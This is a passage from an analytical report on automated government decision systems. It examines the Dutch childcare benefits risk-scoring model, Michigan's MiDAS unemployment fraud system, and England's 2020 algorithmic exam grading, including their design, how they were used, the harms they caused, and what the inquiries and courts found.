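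Sylvana Simons, a member of the 2024 inquiry's committee, set out this timetable while questioning Koemans, a Deloitte manager, under oath. The House's transcript of the hearing, Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), is the fullest account of how the office commissioned the work. Koemans joined the project in mid-June 2013, so he could not confirm the timetable or say how well the model had done in its first test. He did not accept that the office had skipped a pilot, because he understood that the weekend's testing had served as one.

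The office reasonably objected to its earlier method, which sometimes selected for checks everyone who met a single criterion, such as parents whose child was registered at a different address. Staff found that many of these parents were separated and shared care of the child, and that the one claiming the benefit was entitled to it. Koemans testified that the office wanted a model that could weigh many characteristics at once, partly to avoid such pointless checks.

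It used the model for childcare benefit and rent benefit. The finance ministry explained the monthly cycle to parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 26 November 2021. Koemans supplied much of the technical detail.

1. Data analysts and enforcement staff proposed several dozen indicators from experience. For childcare they included income, existing benefit debts, having a partner, the number of children and the distance from home to the childcare provider.
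2. Staff supplied examples of applications that officials had already checked and marked correct or incorrect. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, found the weights that best separated the two groups. It typically kept 10 to 15 indicators.
3. Before each monthly payment, the software scored every draft award. It multiplied each indicator's value by its weight, added up the results to get a total z, and converted this to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z).
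4. The office filtered out awards that had not changed or had gone down, along with cases that would interfere with an objection or complaint. From the rest it took the highest scores, as many as its staff had time to check.
5. It held back payment on those awards. New applicants waited, sometimes for several months, while existing claimants kept their old amount without the increase they had asked for.
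6. An official, called a handler, checked the application against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Handlers did not know the score or why they had received the case.
7. The outcome of the check became a new example, and the team calculated the weights afresh, in principle every month.

"High risk" therefore meant high compared with the other applications that month. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. When the office had more handlers available, it went further down the list.

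Koemans remembered 100 to 150 cases a month for each benefit, and occasionally 300. But the eventual total was nearly 93,000 applications, which averages well over a thousand a month for the two benefits together. He may have misremembered, or the office may have greatly expanded its use of the model after the summer of 2014, when most of his work ended.

### What the examples taught

The label "incorrect" covered both fraud and honest error. Koemans testified that nobody could have separated the two with the data available, and that everyone involved knew this. Another witness told the committee that the model was meant to find errors, not fraud. But the office used one score for both purposes, and ministers presented the model to parliament as a measure against organised fraud.

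The repayment rule also shaped the training data. If an official cancelled an entire award because the parent had fallen €100 short, that award could be labelled incorrect. The model could then get better at predicting which families would fail a very strict check. Many of those families were poor. According to the ministry, officials found errors more often among people who paid a small contribution of their own, and paying a small contribution often raised the score considerably.

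On the day of each monthly run, the office's experts reviewed a selection of cases from the top of the list and agreed that 90% to 95% were high risk. The result reassured Koemans and pleased his client, but the experts were judging whether an application looked risky before anyone had contacted the family. When handlers later completed their checks, they lowered or stopped 60% to 70% of the selected awards. Some of those corrections resulted from missing documents or the strict rule, so even the lower figure does not measure how many families had made a real mistake.

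A random sample would have been a better test, because it would have shown how often officials found fault with applications the model had not picked. Koemans said he had asked for random samples, supplied lists for them and received some of the results as training examples. An earlier witness had told the committee that the office used none. The ministry's 2021 letter mentions randomly selected applications, which supports Koemans's account, but he knew of no report on their results.

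Committee members worried about a feedback loop. If officials mostly check people who resemble earlier suspects, they will mostly find errors among such people, and those errors will train the model to select more of them. The inquiry had evidence that the model kept fishing "in the same corner of the pond". Koemans could not explain this, and pointed out that training cases also came from tips and other checks. But the weight on at least one indicator, nationality, fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship.

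### Nationality among the inputs

The indicator "Dutch citizenship yes/no" raised the score of anyone who did not hold Dutch nationality. Someone with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The Ministerie van Financiën said the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. Trouble with the forms would have justified helping applicants at least as well as it justified a check that delayed payment. The office later offered more explanation in other languages, which may be one reason the indicator lost its predictive value.

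The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects. The office kept using nationality for childcare benefit until October 2018 and for rent benefit until April 2019, and removed it because it no longer predicted much.

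In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. It had also been unnecessary, because the office had less intrusive means available. The authority did not rule that the office should have avoided risk scoring altogether. It imposed a fine in December 2021.

Nationality also entered the model indirectly, through the age of a person's citizen service number, the number the Dutch state gives everyone on its register. According to the office's own data protection assessment, this indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Financiën drew attention to it only in April 2022, in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), after a comparison between about 79,000 people whom handlers had checked and everyone who received the benefits. Single people, people on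 low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those checked.

The ministry said that lacking Dutch nationality could never by itself put someone on the list, and that most people on it would probably have stayed there if any single characteristic had been different. That may well be true of people with very high scores. But for someone just below the cut-off, one indicator could determine whether the benefit arrived that month.

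### Extra hands

Koemans described Deloitte's contract as a secondment, in which the office had hired "hands". About ten Deloitte employees worked on the project over time, and he directed two of them. Their job was to make the existing model "self-learning", so that statistics, not staff, would determine which indicators counted and where the thresholds lay, and then to run it on the applications. Colleagues had told him that Deloitte offered a fuller team with other expertise, but that the office wanted only the technical part.

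The office was responsible for privacy and internal approval, and the assignment contained no data protection requirements. The model already included age, sex and nationality when Koemans arrived, and he kept them. When asked whether such characteristics were necessary, he replied that he was a mathematician and that this was outside his expertise.

He knew of no functional design, the document in which a client normally sets out what a system must do. He had also seen no written reasons for the indicators, so he learned how the model worked by reading its code. The team recorded its checks on the input data and which indicators it used each month, but not the decisions to accept each new version. Koemans now considers this omission unprofessional.

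Each month, somebody at the office had to accept the model before the list went to handlers. The director was involved at first, then another member of the management team, and later the team leader for enforcement and intelligence often gave the approval. They received the experts' percentage and a list of the indicators in use, so each month they could have noticed nationality among the indicators and refused to proceed.

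The data protection assessment could have made the benefits office address the question. An outside party interviewed Koemans for one in the spring of 2014, but he never saw the result. The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the handlers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020 it shut the model down for good because it had not properly described the privacy risks and so did not comply with European data protection law. The office's management adopted an assessment of the model only in March 2021.

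### The score travels

As staff became used to the scores, they found other uses for them. Koemans told the committee that Deloitte had warned the office that the model was not suitable for these uses. The document he then read aloud, which Deloitte had sent to the team leader on 4 January 2016, was milder than his account. It called the scores' growing importance a progressive development, but said this required an excellent and fully up-to-date model and a better understanding of what the scores meant. By then, the office had not retrained the model for several months.

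In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the office had not used the model in its "CAF" investigations, which usually targeted all the parents who used a suspect childcare provider. It had to withdraw that statement in April 2022 because a screening team had been adding the model's risk scores to its assessments of suspected organised abuse and could pass them on to investigators.

The consultancy PwC then tried to establish how far the scores had spread, and Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) reports its findings. The office had taken part in 73 projects in which several public bodies inspected addresses together. In ten of these, it had selected a total of 107 addresses at least partly by risk score, 56 of them for that reason alone. Benefits later changed at 11 of the 107. In one CAF case that began with the scores, the office investigated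 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them.

These numbers are small compared with the 93,000 applications in the monthly checks, but they are incomplete because nobody recorded occasional requests for scores within the office. PwC found no sign that other parts of government had used the scores. Still, for some addresses, the office's only ground for suspicion was a score that ranked applications for one month's checks.

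### The model's share of the harm

In its defence, the ministry says the model never decided whether anyone was entitled to a benefit. Koemans likewise testified that the technical team delivered a list, the office decided to suspend payment, and a person reviewed the file.

The best evidence on what happened next is *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a study published in December 2024 by the benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen. Under the supervision of two outside professors, handlers who had not worked on the model's cases reviewed 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 from other checks. For childcare, the comparison files came from a much cruder rule, "high benefit, high risk", which selected people only because their benefit exceeded a certain amount.

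| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Later recognised as victims of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |
| Handler telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Objected or asked for a review | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Flagged for manual checks on every later change | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The study found no indication that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. The first row is especially striking, because a rule with one criterion and no statistics produced practically the same number of victims. (The office chose the files to represent different outcomes, so these are not the rates among all claimants.)

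The last row fits the conclusion less well. Among childcare awards that the office stopped, handlers flagged 91 of 100 selected by the model and 51 of 100 in the comparison group. The flag seldom led to new demands for evidence, but it meant that an official would check the family's next change by hand.

The study also has large gaps. The comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable because officials had checked many of its members shortly before. The researchers did not judge whether the model had been right to select anyone or whether the handler's decision was correct. They also had no comparison figures for the label "intent or gross negligence", which could disqualify a parent from an affordable payment plan. The office applied this label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model selected. The two professors warned that officials may have been unnecessarily hard on every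 group.

There is good reason to think they were. In the 100 stopped childcare cases selected by the model, the office had sent 92 letters asking for information, and 88 got no reply or an incomplete one. It sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88 cases. By law it had to send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before stopping a benefit, but under some of its procedures it sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time. As in Robodebt, people could lose money because they had not answered a letter. The nearly 93,000 selections led to only about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals, even though most of the childcare objections and review requests in the sample succeeded.

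This evidence supports the view that the harshness came from the rule and the officials who applied it. But the study compares two groups that the office selected for checks in different ways. For a parent who would not otherwise have been checked, the relevant comparison is between selection by the model and no check at all. In December 2021 the Ministry of Finance acknowledged that people with the highest model scores had run a greater risk of a large correction.

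It is not clear how many fewer people the office would have harmed without the model. Its limited number of handlers would presumably have checked other people instead. If they had chosen applications at random, they would probably have found fewer faults and reclaimed less. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model better at finding small mistakes would have done more damage, so improving its accuracy would not have solved the problem.

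A proportionate rule would have prevented most of the ruinous repayments, regardless of the model. The office would still have treated people differently because of their nationality and left some new applicants without money for months while it checked them. Those two harms came from the model and how the office used it. The model contributed to the repayments mainly by selecting who would face an already very harsh system, and it tended to select people who could least afford to repay.

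Having a person decide each case also offered little protection. Handlers did not see the risk score, which may have stopped it from influencing them, but it meant they could not tell a parent what had prompted the check. They could approve awards, and they raised nearly 6,000, but they were told to apply the strict rule.

### After the inquiries

The 2024 inquiry did not accept that human decisions excused the use of the model. According to the benefits office's summary, the committee found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. The committee saw similar failings in other Dutch systems, including SyRI, which linked data from several agencies until a court stopped it in 2020. It concluded that, across these systems, agencies had disregarded legal safeguards in practice and made matters worse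 by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores.

The foreword to the committee's full report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), attributes the events to what individuals chose to do or ignore, not to forces beyond their control. It adds that in some cases things went differently because somebody spoke up. The committee recommended improving legal aid, giving the Data Protection Authority more money, and abolishing the benefits system itself.

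A separate organisation has been compensating parents since 2020, including those harmed by checks that began when the model selected them. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected had been officially recognised as victims. In December 2024 the government had still not decided whether selection by the model should itself entitle people to compensation.

The benefits office still considers some form of risk selection unavoidable because it cannot examine every application by hand. In 2020 it began work on a replacement and decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff chose a few simple signals, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which might mean the tenant does not know which figure to enter. Under this design, the handler knows why the office selected an application and tells the applicant.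 The office tried the method on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021, and in December 2024 it was running a second pilot of a selection model for rent benefit. This time it planned to finish the data protection and human rights assessments before putting the model into regular use.

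## Michigan's unemployment fraud system

On 1 October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to handle benefit claims and look for fraud. MiDAS could find a mismatch in the records, classify it as deliberate fraud by the claimant and start collecting a penalty without an official judging the case. By comparison, Robodebt's software calculated debts, and the Dutch model selected families for officials to check. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reversed nearly 44,000 of the findings from those 22 months.

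Much of the evidence about the system's design comes from *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit by five claimants against agency officials and contractors. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in December 2020 that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" (*Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*). It applied fixed if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees.

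### From a mismatch to a penalty

Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, while employers reported wages every quarter. The agency asked employers to break down each quarter's wages by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS averaged the quarter's total over 13 weeks, a method the agency called "income spreading". MiDAS flagged a claim as possible fraud if wages and benefits fell in the same quarter.

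MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which Lawson describes in the district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to get benefits. The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and everyone else had 14. If a claimant didn't reply in time, the rules produced a finding of intentional fraud. The same happened if the claimant chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, even if the claimant had just denied giving false information.

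Many people had little chance of replying. The system looked back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to check their online accounts. The emails alerting them did not mention eligibility or fraud. Letters kept going to addresses from which the post office had already returned mail.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal a finding of fraud. Anyone overpaid by $500 or more had to repay the money plus a penalty of four times the amount, with interest of 1% a month. If people did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

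Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014, a sign of averaging. The agency calculated her debt as follows:

- Overpayment: 13 × $362 = $4,706
- Penalty: 4 × $4,706 = $18,824
- Total before interest: $23,530

Four-fifths of the bill therefore depended on the agency's finding that Cole had acted on purpose, which it made because she did not answer the questionnaire. She testified that she never received it, although someone had often logged in to her account. She later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency while she was bankrupt.

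### Replacing a mainframe, and the reluctant staff

MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. According to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), the goals included better customer service, more accurate data, stronger security and lower operating costs. The state could have pursued all of these goals while leaving fraud findings to its staff.

But the agency was also short of capacity. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*, a promotional case study about the software supplier, Fast Enterprises, describes an old system overwhelmed by claims during the recession. It credits the new system with a 105% rise in "non-monetary determinations", the type of decision that includes findings of fraud, despite a smaller workforce. That rise is an improvement only if the decisions were sound, and the case study gives no figures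 on that.

Michigan hired a Chicago consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to help write the tender for the software. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the tender required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue decisions automatically when people did not return questionnaires. The state had asked for full automation before it signed the contract with Fast Enterprises in August 2011.

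CSG also studied how the agency handled fraud and found that staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of it because they considered this too punitive. It advised the agency to reverse this culture. It suggested offering claimants fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as saying the overpayment resulted from a mistake. It also recommended spreading wages evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures.

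The staff's reluctance may have let some cheats go, but it may also have been good judgement, because the law required proof of intent and the penalty was heavy. The agency could have found out by re-examining a sample of the cases that staff had decided not to treat as fraud.

CSG proposed that MiDAS recommend whether to find fraud and that an examiner review the recommendation. This stopped short of full automation, which is hard to reconcile with the tender CSG had helped write. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been less work. The agency instead let the software decide. It also ignored CSG's suggestions to make clear in the questionnaire that it concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake. The old form had warned people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud, but the new one did not.

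Fast Enterprises wrote the code, but an agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. The agency's director had the final say over forms, procedures and changes to the system. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had been director until 2011 and later ran the policy group, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell whether he gave this advice to Steve Arwood, the director when MiDAS was launched, or to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who took over in April 2014. Geskey had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal.

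Somebody could have noticed a legal obstacle. Michigan law required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and Lawson thought MiDAS was clearly not one.

Penalties also brought in money. In December 2016 FOX 17, a Michigan television station, reported that the state's contingent fund, which held the penalties, contained at least $150 million. The money would have given officials a reason to keep the system, but it does not show that they automated fraud findings to raise revenue. The reasons for automating in the documents Lawson quotes are speed, quality and the staff's reluctance.

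### Inferring intent from records

Under Michigan law, fraud required an overpayment, a false statement or omission that caused it, and an intent to mislead. Wage records are good evidence of an overpayment if they show weekly earnings. Comparing them with what the claimant reported may also reveal a false statement, but they contain very little about why the claimant made it.

A mismatch between a claimant's report and an employer's can have many innocent causes. The claimant may have reported take-home pay instead of gross pay, or the employer may have entered the wrong dates. Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, both may believe their own account.

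Failing to return the questionnaire adds little evidence of fraud. In an invented example, the agency overpays 1,000 people, of whom 100 lied. If 80 of the liars and half of the 900 honest people don't respond, the rule would label all 530 of them as fraudsters, though only about 15% lied. The answer "I needed the money" is also weak evidence, because it is true of most unemployed people, including those who believe they qualify.

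Officials can sometimes infer intent from what people do. Someone who reports no earnings for ten weeks but receives a payslip every week needs to explain the discrepancy. But an investigator has to hear the explanation and test it, and MiDAS could do neither. Lawson accepted that averaged earnings could be useful for investigating an overpayment, but he considered a finding of fraud based on them alone "neither fair nor impartial".

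Bad data caused some of the trouble. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, that pointed to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. Repairing the fault would have reduced false mismatches, but the software would still have treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof that the claimant had lied.

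### Turning it off

Claimants sued in April 2015, in *Zynda v. Arwood*. That August, Moffett-Massey ordered the agency to stop making automatic findings of fraud, after staff told her that the system was making too many. In September the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system could not determine fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. In November the department formally concluded that Michigan had violated federal law, partly because the state had found intent without having staff assess whether claimants were credible.

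The state's auditor published two audits the next year, one on MiDAS in February and one on services to claimants in April (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services*, 2018). According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the February audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them. The other 92% included cases that judges had dismissed, modified or sent back, so not all of those people had proved their innocence. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. Appeals were also slow, with a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

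The April audit found that the agency had failed to gather and consider supporting information, and to tell people the facts and reasoning behind a finding that they had lied. The audit gave this failure its most serious rating.

### Two reversal rates

The state first re-examined 22,427 cases that it said the computer had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state found 93% of them were wrong and reassigned Moffett-Massey. The state then reviewed the remaining cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results, which cover people who had not appealed.

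| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may still have owed the overpayment.

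The share of bad findings was roughly half as high in cases that involved an investigator, but the investigator may not explain the whole difference. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-handled cases as ones that also included contact with the claimant. People the agency never reached were therefore more likely to be in the computer-only group. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond, so they would have reversed many of the computer's findings for that reason alone.

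It was also unclear which cases were automatic and which involved staff. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but by August it counted 22,589. In court it estimated that only about 14.8% of all its fraud findings might have been automatic. Hyon Pak's case shows how the counts could differ so much. An employee typed answers Pak had handwritten two years earlier into MiDAS, and about four hours later the software moved his cases from "pending adjudication" to closed. An official nonetheless swore that she had decided them.

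A reversal does not always mean that the original finding was false. The US Department of Labor had rejected the use of averaged wages, so reviewers reversed findings based on them unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were slow to do so, and some people who had lied may have had their findings reversed as a result.

The staff-handled cases are more informative when considered separately. By May 2017, reviewers had re-examined 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to averaged wages. So in about 34% of the re-examined staff-handled cases, the agency had found fraud on the basis of averaged wages even though a person was involved.

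Staff could make findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the software. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every step except one. An examiner swore that he had decided her case, and his manager approved the decision. The agency had sent her a questionnaire at an address where she had probably stopped living, and she did not answer it. When she gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, nobody sent the questionnaire again. She won her appeal in 2017.

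Involving staff in a case therefore did not guarantee that anyone exercised judgement, a problem also found in research on human oversight. Staff probably helped most when they reached the claimant and learned something new. To measure how much staff helped, the agency would have had to assign similar cases at random to staff or to the computer.

### The lawsuits

The state settled *Zynda* in February 2017, agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) stressed that many of the reforms were already in place. A new state law also barred findings of fraud based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

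By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Many of the people it had cleared got no refund because they had never paid. The technology writer Robert Charette (2018) reported that legislators had promised to seek at least $30 million in compensation, which he called miserly.

The claimants in *Cahoo* were less successful. They first alleged that people hardly ever reviewed the fraud findings, and in 2019 a federal appeals court let their claim proceed, assuming their allegations were true. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) describes the findings as made without any human involvement. The claimants dropped their allegation about human review after the files showed how often staff had been involved. Lawson found strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a hearing before the state takes their property. But he refused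 to let about 67,000 people sue as a group, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case.

In 2023 a divided appeals court ruled that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims against them. The agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices and given them a chance to appeal months or years before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful. The majority did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw), and claims against Fast Enterprises and CSG were still pending. Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that the panel had sharply criticised the state's use of the system.

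Grant Bauserman brought a separate case in the state courts. In December 2014 the agency had told him that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He protested on time, but it took his tax refund the following June anyway. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone, and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages if it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution and they have no other adequate remedy. The court sent the case back for further proceedings, but the parties later settled, so the courts never decided whether the agency had violated Bauserman's rights.

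## England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Exam boards used a statistical model to calculate grades instead, and on 13 August they issued the results for A levels, the exams pupils take at 18 and universities use to select students. By 17 August the government had abandoned the model and given pupils the grades their teachers had proposed, unless the calculated grade was higher.

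The grading was fully automated, although teachers supplied some of the input. Unlike in Robodebt, the government published the goal, and the regulator consulted the public and tested the model against real results.

### The options in March

Neither Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, nor the Department for Education had a plan for cancelling a whole exam season, according to *Corporate statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025), written for the UK's Covid-19 inquiry. From 2015 the government had also moved A levels and GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, towards final exams and away from coursework and modules, so by March 2020 most pupils had earned few marks that could be used in place of exam results.

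On 15 March officials drafted a paper with six options. Pupils could sit exams on time, later in the summer, in the autumn, or in a reduced form in September. They could also receive statistically adjusted teachers' estimates or a school leaving certificate instead of sitting exams. Ofqual suggested the certificate, which would give the teacher's estimated grade with a brief commentary. It thought the public might have more confidence in this than in adjusted estimates.

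The certificate was not among the three main options that ministers received the next day, according to Ofqual's (2025) evidence to the inquiry. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, seemed to favour exams in September, and officials had reworked the paper mainly to talk him out of that. They recommended holding exams on time, with adjusted estimates as the backup.

On 17 March Ofqual sent the department a paper on how the backup would work. In it, Ofqual anticipated much of what later went wrong. It warned that some pupils would always do far better than their school expected, and that no adjustment could allow for them. The public might think Ofqual had "ignored how well students were actually doing" and marked pupils down because of other pupils' results. Pupils would also have "no obvious mechanism to appeal". A board member who now heads Ofqual wanted pupils' routes to university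 settled separately, so that less would depend on the grades.

Ministers cancelled the exams a day later. A meeting that morning had postponed the question, but by 2.35 pm Williamson had told Ofqual's chief regulator that exams would not go ahead. The department has found no document explaining what happened in between, and says the decision did not result from its officials' advice.

The prime minister's office had doubts about using teachers' assessments, but officials thought cancelling exams had left it little choice. On 19 March the department sent the office a paper that named only one alternative, exams later in the year, and strongly advised against it. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, agreed to calculated grades that night.

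### The direction

In *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual on 31 March to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". He also asked for an appeals process that would check whether the exam boards had used the right data and applied the method correctly. Ofqual legally had to have regard to the direction but did not have to obey it. However, it had little reason to resist, because it already had a statutory duty to keep standards consistent from year to year.

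There were good reasons not to simply accept teachers' grades. Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), cites research suggesting that about half of teachers' estimates are right, a third too high and a sixth too low. Some teachers are also stricter than others, which would disadvantage their pupils. Inflated grades would be unfair to pupils from other years competing for the same university places and jobs. Some schools whose past results had ranged from A* (the top grade) to E submitted no grades below an A.

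Ofqual recognised that there was a case for generosity. The grades were meant to let pupils move on to the next stage of their lives, so giving many of them grades that were too low would do far more damage than giving them grades that were too high. Ofqual gave pupils the benefit of the doubt in some of its calculations, but it did not raise grades overall to protect them, and the first reason it gave was the direction.

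In *Exam results 2020*, written a week after the withdrawal, MacNamara (2020), a senior Cabinet Office official, found it striking that the goal of preventing grade inflation had not been tested early on. She contrasted that goal with how generously the government had handled other effects of the pandemic, for example by supporting wages.

### How the model worked

Ofqual asked schools for two things in each subject: the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and a ranking of the pupils within each grade. It wanted the rankings because teachers are better at comparing pupils with each other than at predicting their grades. For A levels, the exam boards then followed these steps:

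1. They took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and worked out the share of pupils at each grade.
2. They used national data to predict how those earlier pupils should have done, given their GCSE results.
3. They made the same prediction for this year's pupils.
4. They adjusted the school's past share at each grade by the difference between the two predictions. If some pupils had no GCSE results on record, they made a smaller adjustment.
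5. They gave out the resulting number of places at each grade in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. They converted the ranking into notional marks, so that they could adjust grades across the country if the national totals came out too high or too low.

Step 4 can be written as:

Share at a grade = past share + m × (prediction for this year's pupils − prediction for earlier pupils)

Here m is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results are on record.

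In an invented example, a class of 20 pupils is studying history. None of the 60 pupils who took the subject at their school over the past three years got an A*. Leah, this year's best pupil, has excellent GCSE results, and 40% of pupils nationally with similar results go on to get an A*. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no other pupil, past or present, had any chance of an A*, that this year's class otherwise resembles the earlier ones, and that everyone's GCSE results are on record.

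- Predicted A* share for earlier pupils: 0%
- Predicted A* share for this year's class: 0.4 ÷ 20 = 2%
- The class's A* share: 0% + (2% − 0%) = 2%, or 0.4 of a pupil

The nearest whole number is zero, so nobody gets an A*. The table shows the whole class, without the national adjustment in step 6.

| Grade | Pupils in the past three years | Teachers' grades this year | Places under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
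| A* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 24 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 4 |

Leah gets an A, and 8 of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers proposed. Her teachers' A* makes no difference, because the boards used only her rank. Her GCSE results count only as one-twentieth of the class's prediction. With the same results and rank, she would get an A* at a school where one history pupil in 20 usually got one.

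In a normal year, exam boards also use statistics to keep the share of each grade fairly steady, by adjusting the number of marks needed for it. They do this nationally, so a pupil from any school can earn a top grade by scoring enough marks. The 2020 model instead set how many pupils within each school could get each grade. Leah was already first in her class, so she and her teachers could do nothing more to raise her grade.

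The method does not work for very small classes, because the results of a few earlier pupils are a poor guide to how the next few will do. If a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the boards gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and for the smallest groups they relied on them. Those grades tended to be generous, so pupils in small classes did better. MacNamara identified this as the reason the model benefited fee-paying schools.

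### Testing against 2019

Ofqual and the exam boards tested several models by using earlier results to predict pupils' 2019 grades. Ofqual chose the model that predicted grades most accurately without systematically disadvantaging particular groups. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, more than 90% of the model's predictions were within one grade of the real result. These figures exclude schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject.

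The test was easier than the real task because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and instead ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. This gave the model a perfect ranking, which no teacher could have supplied in 2020. The only limitation of this substitute that Ofqual mentioned was that some pupils had tied marks. In the studies it cited, the correlation between teachers' estimates and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85, which is strong, but many pupils could still be ranked in the wrong order.

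"Within one grade" is also a lenient standard. If Leah would have earned an A* in the exam, her A counts as accurate, even though she could lose a university place because of it.

Ofqual also checked whether the errors were related to the sex, ethnicity or poverty of a school's pupils, and found only very small effects. But a model that is fair to poor pupils on average can still give too low a grade to the best pupil in a school with weak past results.

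### Warnings before results day

In the spring, responses to Ofqual's public consultation raised both this problem and the problem of schools whose results were improving. Ofqual answered that it could not correct for either without creating unfairness elsewhere. It had some evidence on improving schools, since only 0.8% of schools and colleges had improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. Assuming that a school's upward trend would continue would therefore often have been wrong.

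On 24 June Sir Jon Coles, a former senior official who ran a large group of schools, wrote to tell the department that the model used teachers' rankings of pupils but not the grades teachers gave them, except in very small groups. Williamson met him on 15 July and then told Ofqual he was concerned about how many grades the model would lower. According to the department, Ofqual said it could not make the model more flexible, and they then discussed appeals.

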